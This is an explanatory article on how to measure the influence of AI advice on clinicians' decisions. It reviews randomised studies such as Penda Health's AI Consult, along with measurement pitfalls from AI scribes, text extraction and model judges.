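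Their statistical work concentrates on whether the advice made decisions more accurate overall, which can be tested by showing the advice in a random selection of cases. Accuracy is hard to measure because a judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Researchers can see how someone behaves after release without cash bail only if the judge released them that way, just as a biopsy result exists only for patients who had a biopsy. But random selection puts the same mix of people in the groups with and without advice, so the unobserved outcomes cancel out when researchers compare the groups' error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in the accuracy of the judges' decisions.

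Dividing cases into groups can narrow the limits. Suppose half the cases in the 70% and 55% example are easy, with the match rate rising from 90% without the advice to 95% with it, and half are hard, with the rate rising from 20% to 45%. At most 10% of the easy decisions can have changed to match the advice, because only 10% didn't match without it. At most 45% of the hard decisions can have changed to match, because only 45% match with the advice. The overall maximum falls from 45% to 27.5%.

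If no clinician rejects the recommended option because the system advised it, a is exactly 15%. This assumption may fail if some clinicians distrust the system.

### A list of diagnoses, shown or hidden

An experiment in Japan produced almost exactly the percentages in this example. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 vignettes and two minutes for each. A random half of the physicians also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The system generated the list from information that patients had entered before they met a doctor, so its advice was independent of the physicians' judgment.

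In the group that saw the AI's list, 70.2% of the diagnoses physicians wrote down were on it, compared with 55.1% in the group that didn't see it. Harada and colleagues conclude that the list affected at least 15% of diagnoses. They are right to say "at least", because the share could be as high as 45%.

The AI's list had more effect on the diagnoses physicians were less confident in. It raised the match between their diagnoses and the list by 10.2 points for the diagnosis they ranked first and by 18.6 points for the one they ranked third. The overall increase was also about 15 points in the eight cases where the list did not contain the right diagnosis, so the physicians were not just selecting the AI's good suggestions.

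The published margin of error, from 8.9 to 21.4 points, is probably too narrow. It treats 975 diagnoses as independent although they came from 22 people, and the researchers chose this measure after the trial. The subgroups are even smaller, so the difference of less than 10 points among senior physicians could be due to chance. Most senior physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns had looked at it soon after reading the case. Interns could have matched the list more often because they had less experience or because they looked at it earlier.

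### Four conditions for prescribing

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Every doctor worked under four conditions, each with different patients: no additional information, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most.

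| Information shown | Average difference from fluid doses without it | p |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.872 |
| AI's dose | 90 ml per hour | 0.002 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.007 |

The researchers counted differences in both directions as positive, so random variation between doctors doesn't average out to zero. This is why a difference of 70 is no evidence of an effect, even though 90 is strong evidence. Much of the 90 is probably random variation too, and only the excess is due to the AI. The results for vasopressors were similar, and the explanation did not increase the AI's influence on either drug.

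Displaying advice at random can also reveal changes in how much doctors differ from each other, which an average shift would conceal. Doctors' doses became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than the average without advice, as they would if some doctors followed the suggestion and others ignored it. They became less varied when the suggested dose was lower than that average.

Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's. Their attitudes to AI in general didn't predict how close their doses were either. Nagendran and colleagues therefore question whether self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

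However, the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's dose measures only agreement. The lack of correlation shows that doctors who liked the explanations did not choose doses closer to the AI's, but it does not show whether the advice changed their doses more than other doctors'.

### Separating the advice from its label

The doses suggested by the AI changed prescriptions more than those suggested by other doctors, but doctors didn't necessarily trust the AI more. The two sources suggested different doses, and the AI's may have been further from what doctors would have prescribed without advice. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the advice the same and randomise only its label.

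Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label. The label had no clear effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses.

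An experiment that compares labels can show no effect even if the advice changes many decisions. If advice changes 40% of decisions under either label, the effect of the label is zero. Gaube and colleagues could tell that the advice mattered because they also randomised which X-rays came with wrong advice. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better.

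Every participant received advice, though, so the experiment can't show how much of this gap arose because right advice helped and how much because wrong advice hurt. For example, if radiologists working alone would have been nearly as accurate as they were with right advice, most of the gap is harm from wrong advice.

The same problem affects the finding that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed every case with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues describe these doctors as susceptible, but each doctor had only two such cases and might have misdiagnosed both without any advice.

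A more recent experiment also found that internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human specialist (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026). But adoption rates can include decisions that doctors would have made without the advice.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) avoids this problem by recording each physician's initial opinion. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians decide on the diagnosis and treatment of written cases of possible urinary tract infection, then receive a diagnostic signal and decide again. The study presents the signal to a random selection of physicians as an AI prediction, and to the others as a dipstick test result with the same accuracy.

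### Wrong classifications that seem to come true

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, kept the source of the advice constant and varied its classification of otherwise identical patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive, but the treatment worked equally well in both groups. After each decision to treat or not, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

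In the first experiment, the treatment was useful, and physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. In the second, it was useless, and the figures were 78% and 37%. The patients differed only in their classification, so the classification caused the gaps. But every physician saw the classifications, so we can't tell whether the "highly sensitive" classification encouraged treatment, the other discouraged it, or both.

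The first experiment also illustrates how influence can make bad advice look accurate. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the treatment and a 20% chance without it. At the rates at which physicians treated them, the expected recovery rates are

highly sensitive: 0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% ≈ 65%

less sensitive: 0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20% ≈ 48%

The AI's meaningless classification would appear to predict recovery because physicians had acted on it. They could have discovered the error by comparing only treated patients, who were equally likely to recover whether or not the AI had classified them as "highly sensitive". But they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51.0 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

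In the second experiment, the ratings were 67.6 and 47.2 for a treatment that did nothing. The AI's advice doesn't fully explain these ratings, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease except what the experiment told them, so relying on the AI at first was reasonable. They might well resist a wrong classification more often in a disease they treat every week.

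### Shadow mode at Penda Health

From January to April 2025, Penda Health ran a large test of random display in ordinary clinics, giving AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without it).

The software ran in shadow mode for clinicians without access and stored the model's green, yellow or red ratings, so the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have received.

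Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last rating was red in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians with access had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged. If they changed it, the next rating might be yellow or green. Clinicians can also correct or complete an entry without prompting, and the shadow group shows how often visits end in red when nobody sees the alerts.

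At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts seemed to have little effect. Penda found that the system was often too slow and that some clinicians wrote their notes too late to act on an alert. It made the software faster, coached clinicians and told those with AI Consult how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues'. Their rate then fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at 40%. The 20-point difference is the combined effect of the alerts, the coaching and the comparison with colleagues. A clinic that only installed the software might see a much smaller effect.

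A clinician whose manager tracks red alerts also has a reason to satisfy the model, whether or not the model is right. Independent physicians therefore reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found these reductions in errors:

| Type of error | First month | After Penda began coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
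| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance, but all four later reductions were statistically significant. The later reductions amount to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. When Penda called patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance. AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

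Reviewers' ratings can also be used to check the alerts. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the last rating for diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. For investigations, the colour did not predict errors, so clearing a red alert there may not have been a sign of fewer errors.

### When clinicians learn to anticipate the alerts

The share of visits in which the model's first rating in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. In the shadow group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda adjusted the system's thresholds during the first month, but the shadow group's steady rate suggests this did not cause the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before an alert appeared.

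The advice had changed what clinicians entered into the system. For example, Penda had instructed the model to give a red rating when vital signs were missing, so after several of these alerts a clinician might start recording vital signs earlier. A separate question is whether clinicians were also examining patients more thoroughly or only learning which omissions trigger an alert.

This learning accounts for much of the system's influence. By the end, the gap between the groups was 10 to 15 points in visits that started in red and about 20 points in visits that ended in red. So perhaps half or more of the final gap existed before clinicians saw the relevant alert. This is a rough estimate because a visit can start in red for one category and end in red for another. Still, counting only clinicians' reactions to displayed alerts would miss a large part of the effect.

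It also means later alerts in the two groups were no longer comparable. At the start, red alerts in the shadow and AI groups came from similar notes. Later, clinicians with AI Consult had already avoided the problems that were easiest to anticipate, so their remaining alerts concerned different problems. Those alerts may also have come increasingly from clinicians who paid little attention to the system. Among the clinicians who responded best, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero, but among those who responded worst, it rose again towards the end.

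Comparing how often the groups resolved their red alerts would therefore be misleading. The same problem affects a published result that AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert for diagnosis. Access to the system helped determine which visits had a red alert, so this result no longer compares randomly selected groups. The 16.0% reduction does not have this problem, because it covers visits regardless of their alerts.

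Penda could measure the immediate effect of an alert on clinicians who have already learned from the system by hiding a random selection of their alerts just after the model produces them. The clinician's notes up to that moment would not depend on whether the alert was going to appear. Hiding warnings about possible harm would be hard to justify for the most serious alerts but may be acceptable for yellow ones. Measuring the total effect, including what clinicians had learned from the system, would still require the comparison with clinicians who never had access.

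### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A second evaluation tested whether the system improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. This time, the officers had no additional incentives to use it.

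The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

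The change of direction probably reflects where the patients were treated. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics, a simple comparison can make the group that saw more patients there look worse. The trial was also sized to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

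Experts reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or treated newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients.

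The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures measure agreement, and they can't be used to calculate influence because Penda switched the system off for the control group instead of running it in shadow mode. If clinicians would have made the same changes without an alert in 60% of cases, the alerts would account for about 17 percentage points of the 77% in which clinicians followed the advice at least partly. If they would have done so in 20% of cases, the alerts would account for about 57 points.

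The system may have influenced the control group too. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began four days later in largely the same clinics, with a new random assignment. Many clinicians in the control group had therefore probably used AI Consult during the previous three months. If they continued to avoid mistakes they had learned to anticipate from using it, the trial measured the benefit of current access but missed the lasting benefit of earlier use.

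## Can the handling of text produce the result by itself?

Software that reads clinicians' notes can make advice appear to change decisions when the advice has changed only the wording of the notes. Showing the advice at random doesn't prevent this, because clinicians who see it may write longer or differently worded notes, and the software may make different mistakes on those notes than on the notes of clinicians who don't see it.

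### One sentence on its way through the software

Suppose a doctor thinks, "Probably viral, but I can't rule out pneumonia. X-ray if no better by Friday." The handling of these words could produce a false result at four points.

Text handling can make advice look influential if the system summarises the doctor's note before passing it to the advising model. Suppose the doctor writes that an infection is probably viral but could be pneumonia. If the summary is only "viral infection", the model may suggest pneumonia. If the doctor's final note then mentions pneumonia, a researcher who treats the summary as the initial opinion will count a switch to the advice, even though the doctor had already considered pneumonia. If the summary is instead "suspected pneumonia", the model may repeat a stronger suspicion than the doctor had. Researchers can avoid counting the false switch by storing the doctor's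 original sentence and comparing the final decision with that.

Text handling can also affect the record after the decision, if the system drafts the note. The draft might read "Pneumonia. X-ray on Friday." If the doctor signs it unchanged, the record contains a diagnosis the doctor never made.

A program then searches the notes for diagnoses. It easily finds "pneumonia" in the draft but may miss a colleague's "?LRTI", short for possible lower respiratory tract infection. Finally, a model judge may grade the tidy note higher than the abbreviated one, even if both doctors made the same decision.

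### Notes by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examines clinicians' edits to the assessment and plan, the part of the note that contains the diagnosis and next steps, as drafted by a scribe in routine use. A researcher who treats this part as the clinician's decision may be reading a model's version of that decision, which the clinician approved.

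Physicians can approve notes that contain errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the invented procedures, but the least experienced left them in. A study that counted treatments in that physician's notes would have included two that never happened. Six drafts omitted something, but when the physicians wrote the same notes themselves, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so unaided notes are not a perfect standard either.

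Drafts may also express more certainty than the clinician has. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts by two commercial AI scribes with clinicians' final versions in 62,811 sections of notes. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging terms such as "likely" in 4,803 sections that had none, and removed all such terms in 3,135.

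The edits added hedging terms, but they also made the reworded passages longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The published counts work out to about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before the edits and 3.0 after, so the extra text could account for nearly all of the increase. The increase may therefore not show that the drafts were too certain. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. The most frequent replacement, "possibly" for "likely", does change the meaning, but it occurred only 71 times.

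Scribes can also change how many diagnoses a note contains. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a cancer practice in Texas where diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. They point out that such increases often reflect conditions that busy clinicians used to leave out. But a longer list is more likely to contain whatever an AI system advised. If each recorded diagnosis independently had a 20% chance of matching the advice, going from three diagnoses to four would raise the chance that a note contains a match from 49% to 59%, even if no clinician changed their mind.

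### Drafted replies to patients

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied how closely clinicians' replies to patients follow a model's draft. Six cancer doctors answered invented patient messages, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

The researchers sorted the content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in. The edited replies did not differ detectably from the drafts (p = 0.81) but differed clearly from the doctors' own replies (p < 0.0001). Instructions to come in were less common in the drafts than in the doctors' own replies, while education and advice on self-care were more common.

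Doctors who answered the same message also agreed more when they edited a model's draft than when they wrote the reply themselves. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment and not just its phrasing. But two doctors who keep most of the same draft will write similar replies even if they disagree about the patient, so the edited reply is good evidence of what the patient would be told but much weaker evidence of what the doctor thinks.

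*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine surgeons at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but he left in the advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

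Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated the edited drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers written from scratch. However, 76% of the "edited" answers were GPT-4o's unchanged drafts, so the ratings mostly reflect the quality of GPT-4o's answers and are not evidence that the drafts improved the surgeons' judgement.

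An unchanged draft may not mean that the doctor found it acceptable. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

Clinicians seem to keep less of the drafts in everyday work, where they can ignore them. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft for 58% of replies, but only 43% of those, about a quarter of the total, had more than a 10% match with the draft. That quarter retained a median of 86% of the draft's words. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use of drafts in live pilots, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used.

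Clinicians may have kept drafts they already agreed with, so even 86% retention doesn't measure influence. Replies that clinicians started from a blank page contained a median of 16% of the draft's words. This is a rough estimate of how much overlap arises without copying, because these clinicians could see the draft before they rejected it.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The replies that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues classed as matching less than 10% of the draft still contained a median of 58% of its words by the other measure. Neither measure weights words by importance. Changing "1 week" to "2 weeks" in a 50-word reply leaves 96% of the words intact but doubles the waiting time.

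### How unequal extraction creates an effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether advice makes clinicians diagnose pneumonia more often. A program searches their notes for the diagnosis. Its sensitivity is the share of notes with the diagnosis in which the program finds it, and its specificity is the share of notes without the diagnosis in which the program finds none.

In this invented example, clinicians diagnose pneumonia in 30% of patients whether or not they see the advice, so the advice has no effect. The program's specificity is 95% in both groups. But clinicians who have seen the advice tend to use its standard wording, which the program recognises more easily. Its sensitivity is therefore 95% for their notes and 80% for the others. The rate it measures is

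measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With 1,000 notes in each group, the expected results are:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a pneumonia diagnosis | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, found by the program | 240 | 285 |
| False detections in other notes | 35 | 35 |
| Measured rate | 27.5% | 32.0% |

The advice seems to have raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.03. A larger study would make this false result look more certain. The program's overall accuracy wouldn't raise suspicion either, since the program classifies 90.5% of the notes correctly in one group and 95% in the other.

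Unequal extraction can also hide a real effect. If the advice had reduced the true rate from 30% to 25%, the program would have measured 27.5% in both groups.

Errors that are equal in both groups have a different result. Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity 95% for all notes, and the advice raises the true rate from 30% to 40%. The measured rates are 27.5% and 35%, a difference of 7.5 points instead of 10. In general,

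measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Errors that are the same in both groups therefore shrink a real difference but can't create one where none exists. Whether a program makes the same errors in both groups thus matters more than how many it makes.

The errors could also favour the unaided group. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) finds that clinicians replace some everyday expressions in AI-drafted notes with clinical terms. A program that searches for clinical terms could therefore miss more diagnoses in drafts that clinicians left unedited.

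### Model judges

A model judge can introduce the same kind of unequal error if it scores one group's notes too high. One possible reason is self-preference, a tendency to score its own text higher than equally good text from another source. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the model's text may be better.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates a judge's preference for its own text from the text's actual quality by comparing the judge's scores with reference scores for quality. For example, suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and another model's answers 6, while the reference scores are 7.5 and 6. The judge's preference accounts for only 0.5 of the 2-point gap. The paper identifies style as one factor that affects self-preference, so a judge might also favor notes that merely resemble a model's writing.

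Judges also have other biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that they tend to favour longer texts and may change their choice when the same answers appear in a different order. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that attribute a text to the judge or to another author can bias the result, so researchers should remove them. These biases probably affect a judge less when it only checks whether a diagnosis is on a list, as in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, than when it grades overall quality.

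Penda Health's evaluation of AI Consult allows a direct comparison with human raters. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, received the same instructions as the physicians who reviewed the visit records. Korom and colleagues report the following reductions in errors among clinicians with AI Consult:

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
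| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The differences for diagnosis could easily be due to chance, because the physicians' uncertainty range is wide (6.9% to 24.2%). For treatment, the physicians' range (6.8% to 18.3%) does not overlap with GPT-4.1's (19.4% to 23.7%), and the ranges for history-taking don't overlap either.

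The models may have overrated the AI group's notes. AI Consult ran on an OpenAI model, and clinicians who had spent weeks clearing its alerts may have learned to write notes that similar models rate highly. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility themselves as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it.

The gap between models and physicians was largest for history-taking, where a longer note is most easily mistaken for better work. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The extra text may have described real improvements, since physicians also found far fewer errors in history-taking. AI does not always lengthen notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes were 690 characters shorter with an AI scribe, so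 a bias towards length would favour the unaided group in that study.

But the physicians' estimates may have been too low. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than chance (kappa 0.22). If this inconsistency affects both groups equally, it makes a real difference between them look smaller. Part of the gap may also be unrelated to the raters' preferences, because GPT-4.1's estimate for treatment shrank after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics.

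The models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. For history-taking, GPT-4.1's rating was within one point of a physician's on the five-point scale in 87% of cases, while two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other in 78%. This supports using models as raters, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards the AI group. The program in the pneumonia example was right about 93% of the time and still produced an apparent effect where none existed. A better test would compare the models' ratings with physicians' ratings of the same visits, separately in each group.

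### Running the software without the advice

Researchers can test the software alone with a placebo run. They take notes by clinicians who saw no advice and pass a random half through the same summarising or drafting step that handles the AI group's notes, with the advice left blank. The decisions in the two halves can differ only by chance, so any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the software.

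A related test is to delete the stored advice from the AI group's records before extraction. If the number of pneumonia diagnoses then falls sharply, the program was probably counting the word "pneumonia" in the alerts as the clinician's decision.

A placebo run would not reveal the problem in the pneumonia example. The program's sensitivity differed there because clinicians had borrowed wording from the advice, and clinicians who never saw the advice can't borrow from it.

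To test whether wording caused the 4.5-point difference, researchers can have a model rewrite all the notes in one style and at a similar length, then repeat the extraction or grading. If the difference disappears, wording probably caused it. But the model could change "can't rule out pneumonia" to "pneumonia", or omit it, so someone has to compare a sample of the rewritten notes with the originals. Rewriting also can't restore facts that a brief note omitted, so a difference that remains afterward may still come from fuller notes rather than different decisions.

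### Checking each group against human readers

The most direct way to find unequal extraction is to have experts read a random sample of notes from each group and compare their findings with the program's. If the experts find that sensitivity is 80% in one group and 95% in the other, researchers can recover the true rates:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

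This gives 30% for both groups. But if the researchers combine the samples, they get an average sensitivity of 87.5%, and the formula gives 27.3% without the advice and 32.7% with it. The correction increases the false difference from 4.5 to about 5.5 points.

Checking each group separately requires large samples. Among 200 random notes per group, only about 60 would contain a pneumonia diagnosis, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

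The experts should not know which group a note comes from. At Penda, the 108 physicians who rated visits had no information about AI Consult or the purpose of the study. About a quarter of the visits were each rated independently by two physicians, which showed how consistent the ratings were. Blinding prevents raters from favouring the AI group on purpose or because they expect it to do better. However, a blinded rater who likes long, orderly notes could still give the AI group better ratings if its notes are longer and more orderly.

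### Correcting the result with the sample

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining a program's labels for a large collection of texts with expert labels for a random sample. It is designed for social scientists, who often use language models to classify documents. In one simulation, the program labelled 90% of documents correctly, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

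In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected rate = program's rate in all notes + average of (expert label − program's label) in the sample

where a label is 1 if the note contains the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. In the pneumonia example, with 200 notes from each group in the sample, the expected results are:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the program missed | 12 | 3 |
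| False detections | 7 | 7 |
| Correction | (12 − 7) ÷ 200 = +2.5 points | (3 − 7) ÷ 200 = −2 points |
| Program's rate in all notes | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| Corrected rate | 30% | 30% |

The correction removes the false effect on average, but the corrected difference is still uncertain. If the full collection is very large, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with about 9 points if the researchers ignore the program and use only the 400 expert labels. Detecting an effect of 2 or 3 points would require experts to read many more notes.

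The full method also trains a second model to predict the expert labels and gives more weight to notes that were less likely to be selected. Researchers can therefore have experts read more of the difficult notes, as long as every note has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The method remains valid even if the program is badly biased, but a poor program makes the result less precise. The method would fail if the experts read only the notes that were easiest to obtain.

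It also assumes that the experts are right, which is doubtful when physicians disagree as often as they did at Penda. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second stage. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and a more authoritative reviewer labels a random subset of it, which can be weighted toward cases where the raters disagreed. The reviewer's labels correct the raters' labels, which in turn correct the program's. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the reviewer's labels alone, as long as the ordinary raters' labels were informative.

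The reviewer, however, sees the same note as the program and the raters. If a clinician signs a draft that records clear lungs without having listened to the patient's chest, all three may report clear lungs even though nobody made that finding. Only someone who was with the patient could correct the record.

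## Did care improve, or only the written record?

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a physician examine every patient whose written care plan they assessed. They ran the study in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Feedback from a language model led health workers to change most of their plans. Academic reviewers who read the notes thought the changes improved the plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

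### Two plans for each patient

Each of the 660 visits followed the same steps:

1. A community health extension worker, who holds a three-year diploma, saw the patient and wrote a draft note with the symptoms, examination findings, diagnosis and plan. The plan could be conditional, for example a malaria drug only if a malaria test was positive.
2. The record software sent the draft to a language model, and the health worker could revise it after reading the feedback.
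3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Nobody carried out the health worker's plan.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. By the next day, in most cases, the physician had read the test results and rated the draft and the revised plan without knowing which was which.

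*Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model as GPT-4. In one example of its feedback, the patient has a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker plans to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model advises measuring the pressure again and, if it stays high, treating it before starting naproxen.

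The software stored the draft before the model answered, so the health worker's initial opinion is known. The same health worker wrote the draft and the revised note for the same patient, so differences between patients cancel out. The requested tests differed between the two versions in 33% of visits, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%.

Some of these changes may not have been due to the feedback. Health workers might have corrected some drafts by rereading them, and they may have taken less care over a draft that they expected to revise. Having them reread drafts without feedback would have measured this, but the methods preregistered in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) did not include such a step. This matters less for the quality of the plans, because if feedback and rereading together brought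 little improvement, feedback alone probably brought little too, unless rereading made the plans worse.

The model also received the health worker's diagnosis and plan, which informed its advice. The paired notes show what the health worker thought before seeing the advice, but not how much of the advice merely repeated it.

Health workers said that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported errors in the feedback in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because they had to explain any error they reported. When they left the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

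### Ratings by the physicians who examined the patients

In the first weeks, physicians always saw the draft before the revised plan because of a software fault. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analysed ratings only from the 491 later visits, in which the order was random. Of these, 450 had ratings. Physicians judged whichever plan they read first more harshly, so including the early visits would have made the feedback look more helpful than it was.

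| Problem according to the on-site physician | Draft plans | Change after feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |

The only statistically significant reductions were in missing medication and missing care instructions. Tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful also rose significantly, from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. For treatment errors overall, the standard error implies a range from about 4 points fewer to 2 points more, so a large average improvement is unlikely.

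The error rates in the drafts were high partly because the physicians had information the health workers lacked, including test results. This affected both plans equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. However, physicians did not rate the second plan separately if they saw no meaningful difference between the two, so any improvement they overlooked counted as no improvement.

Physicians also estimated how much healthy life each patient would lose if the health worker's plan were followed instead of the physician's. The scale's reference points for an adult were a loss of 2.5 hours for an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, about two months for untreated malaria, and 23 years for the wrong antibiotics for septic shock. The average loss fell by 147 hours after the feedback, but the standard error was 353 hours, because a few errors that each lose years of healthy life can dominate the average.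 In about half of the cases, physicians expected the two plans to cause equal harm.

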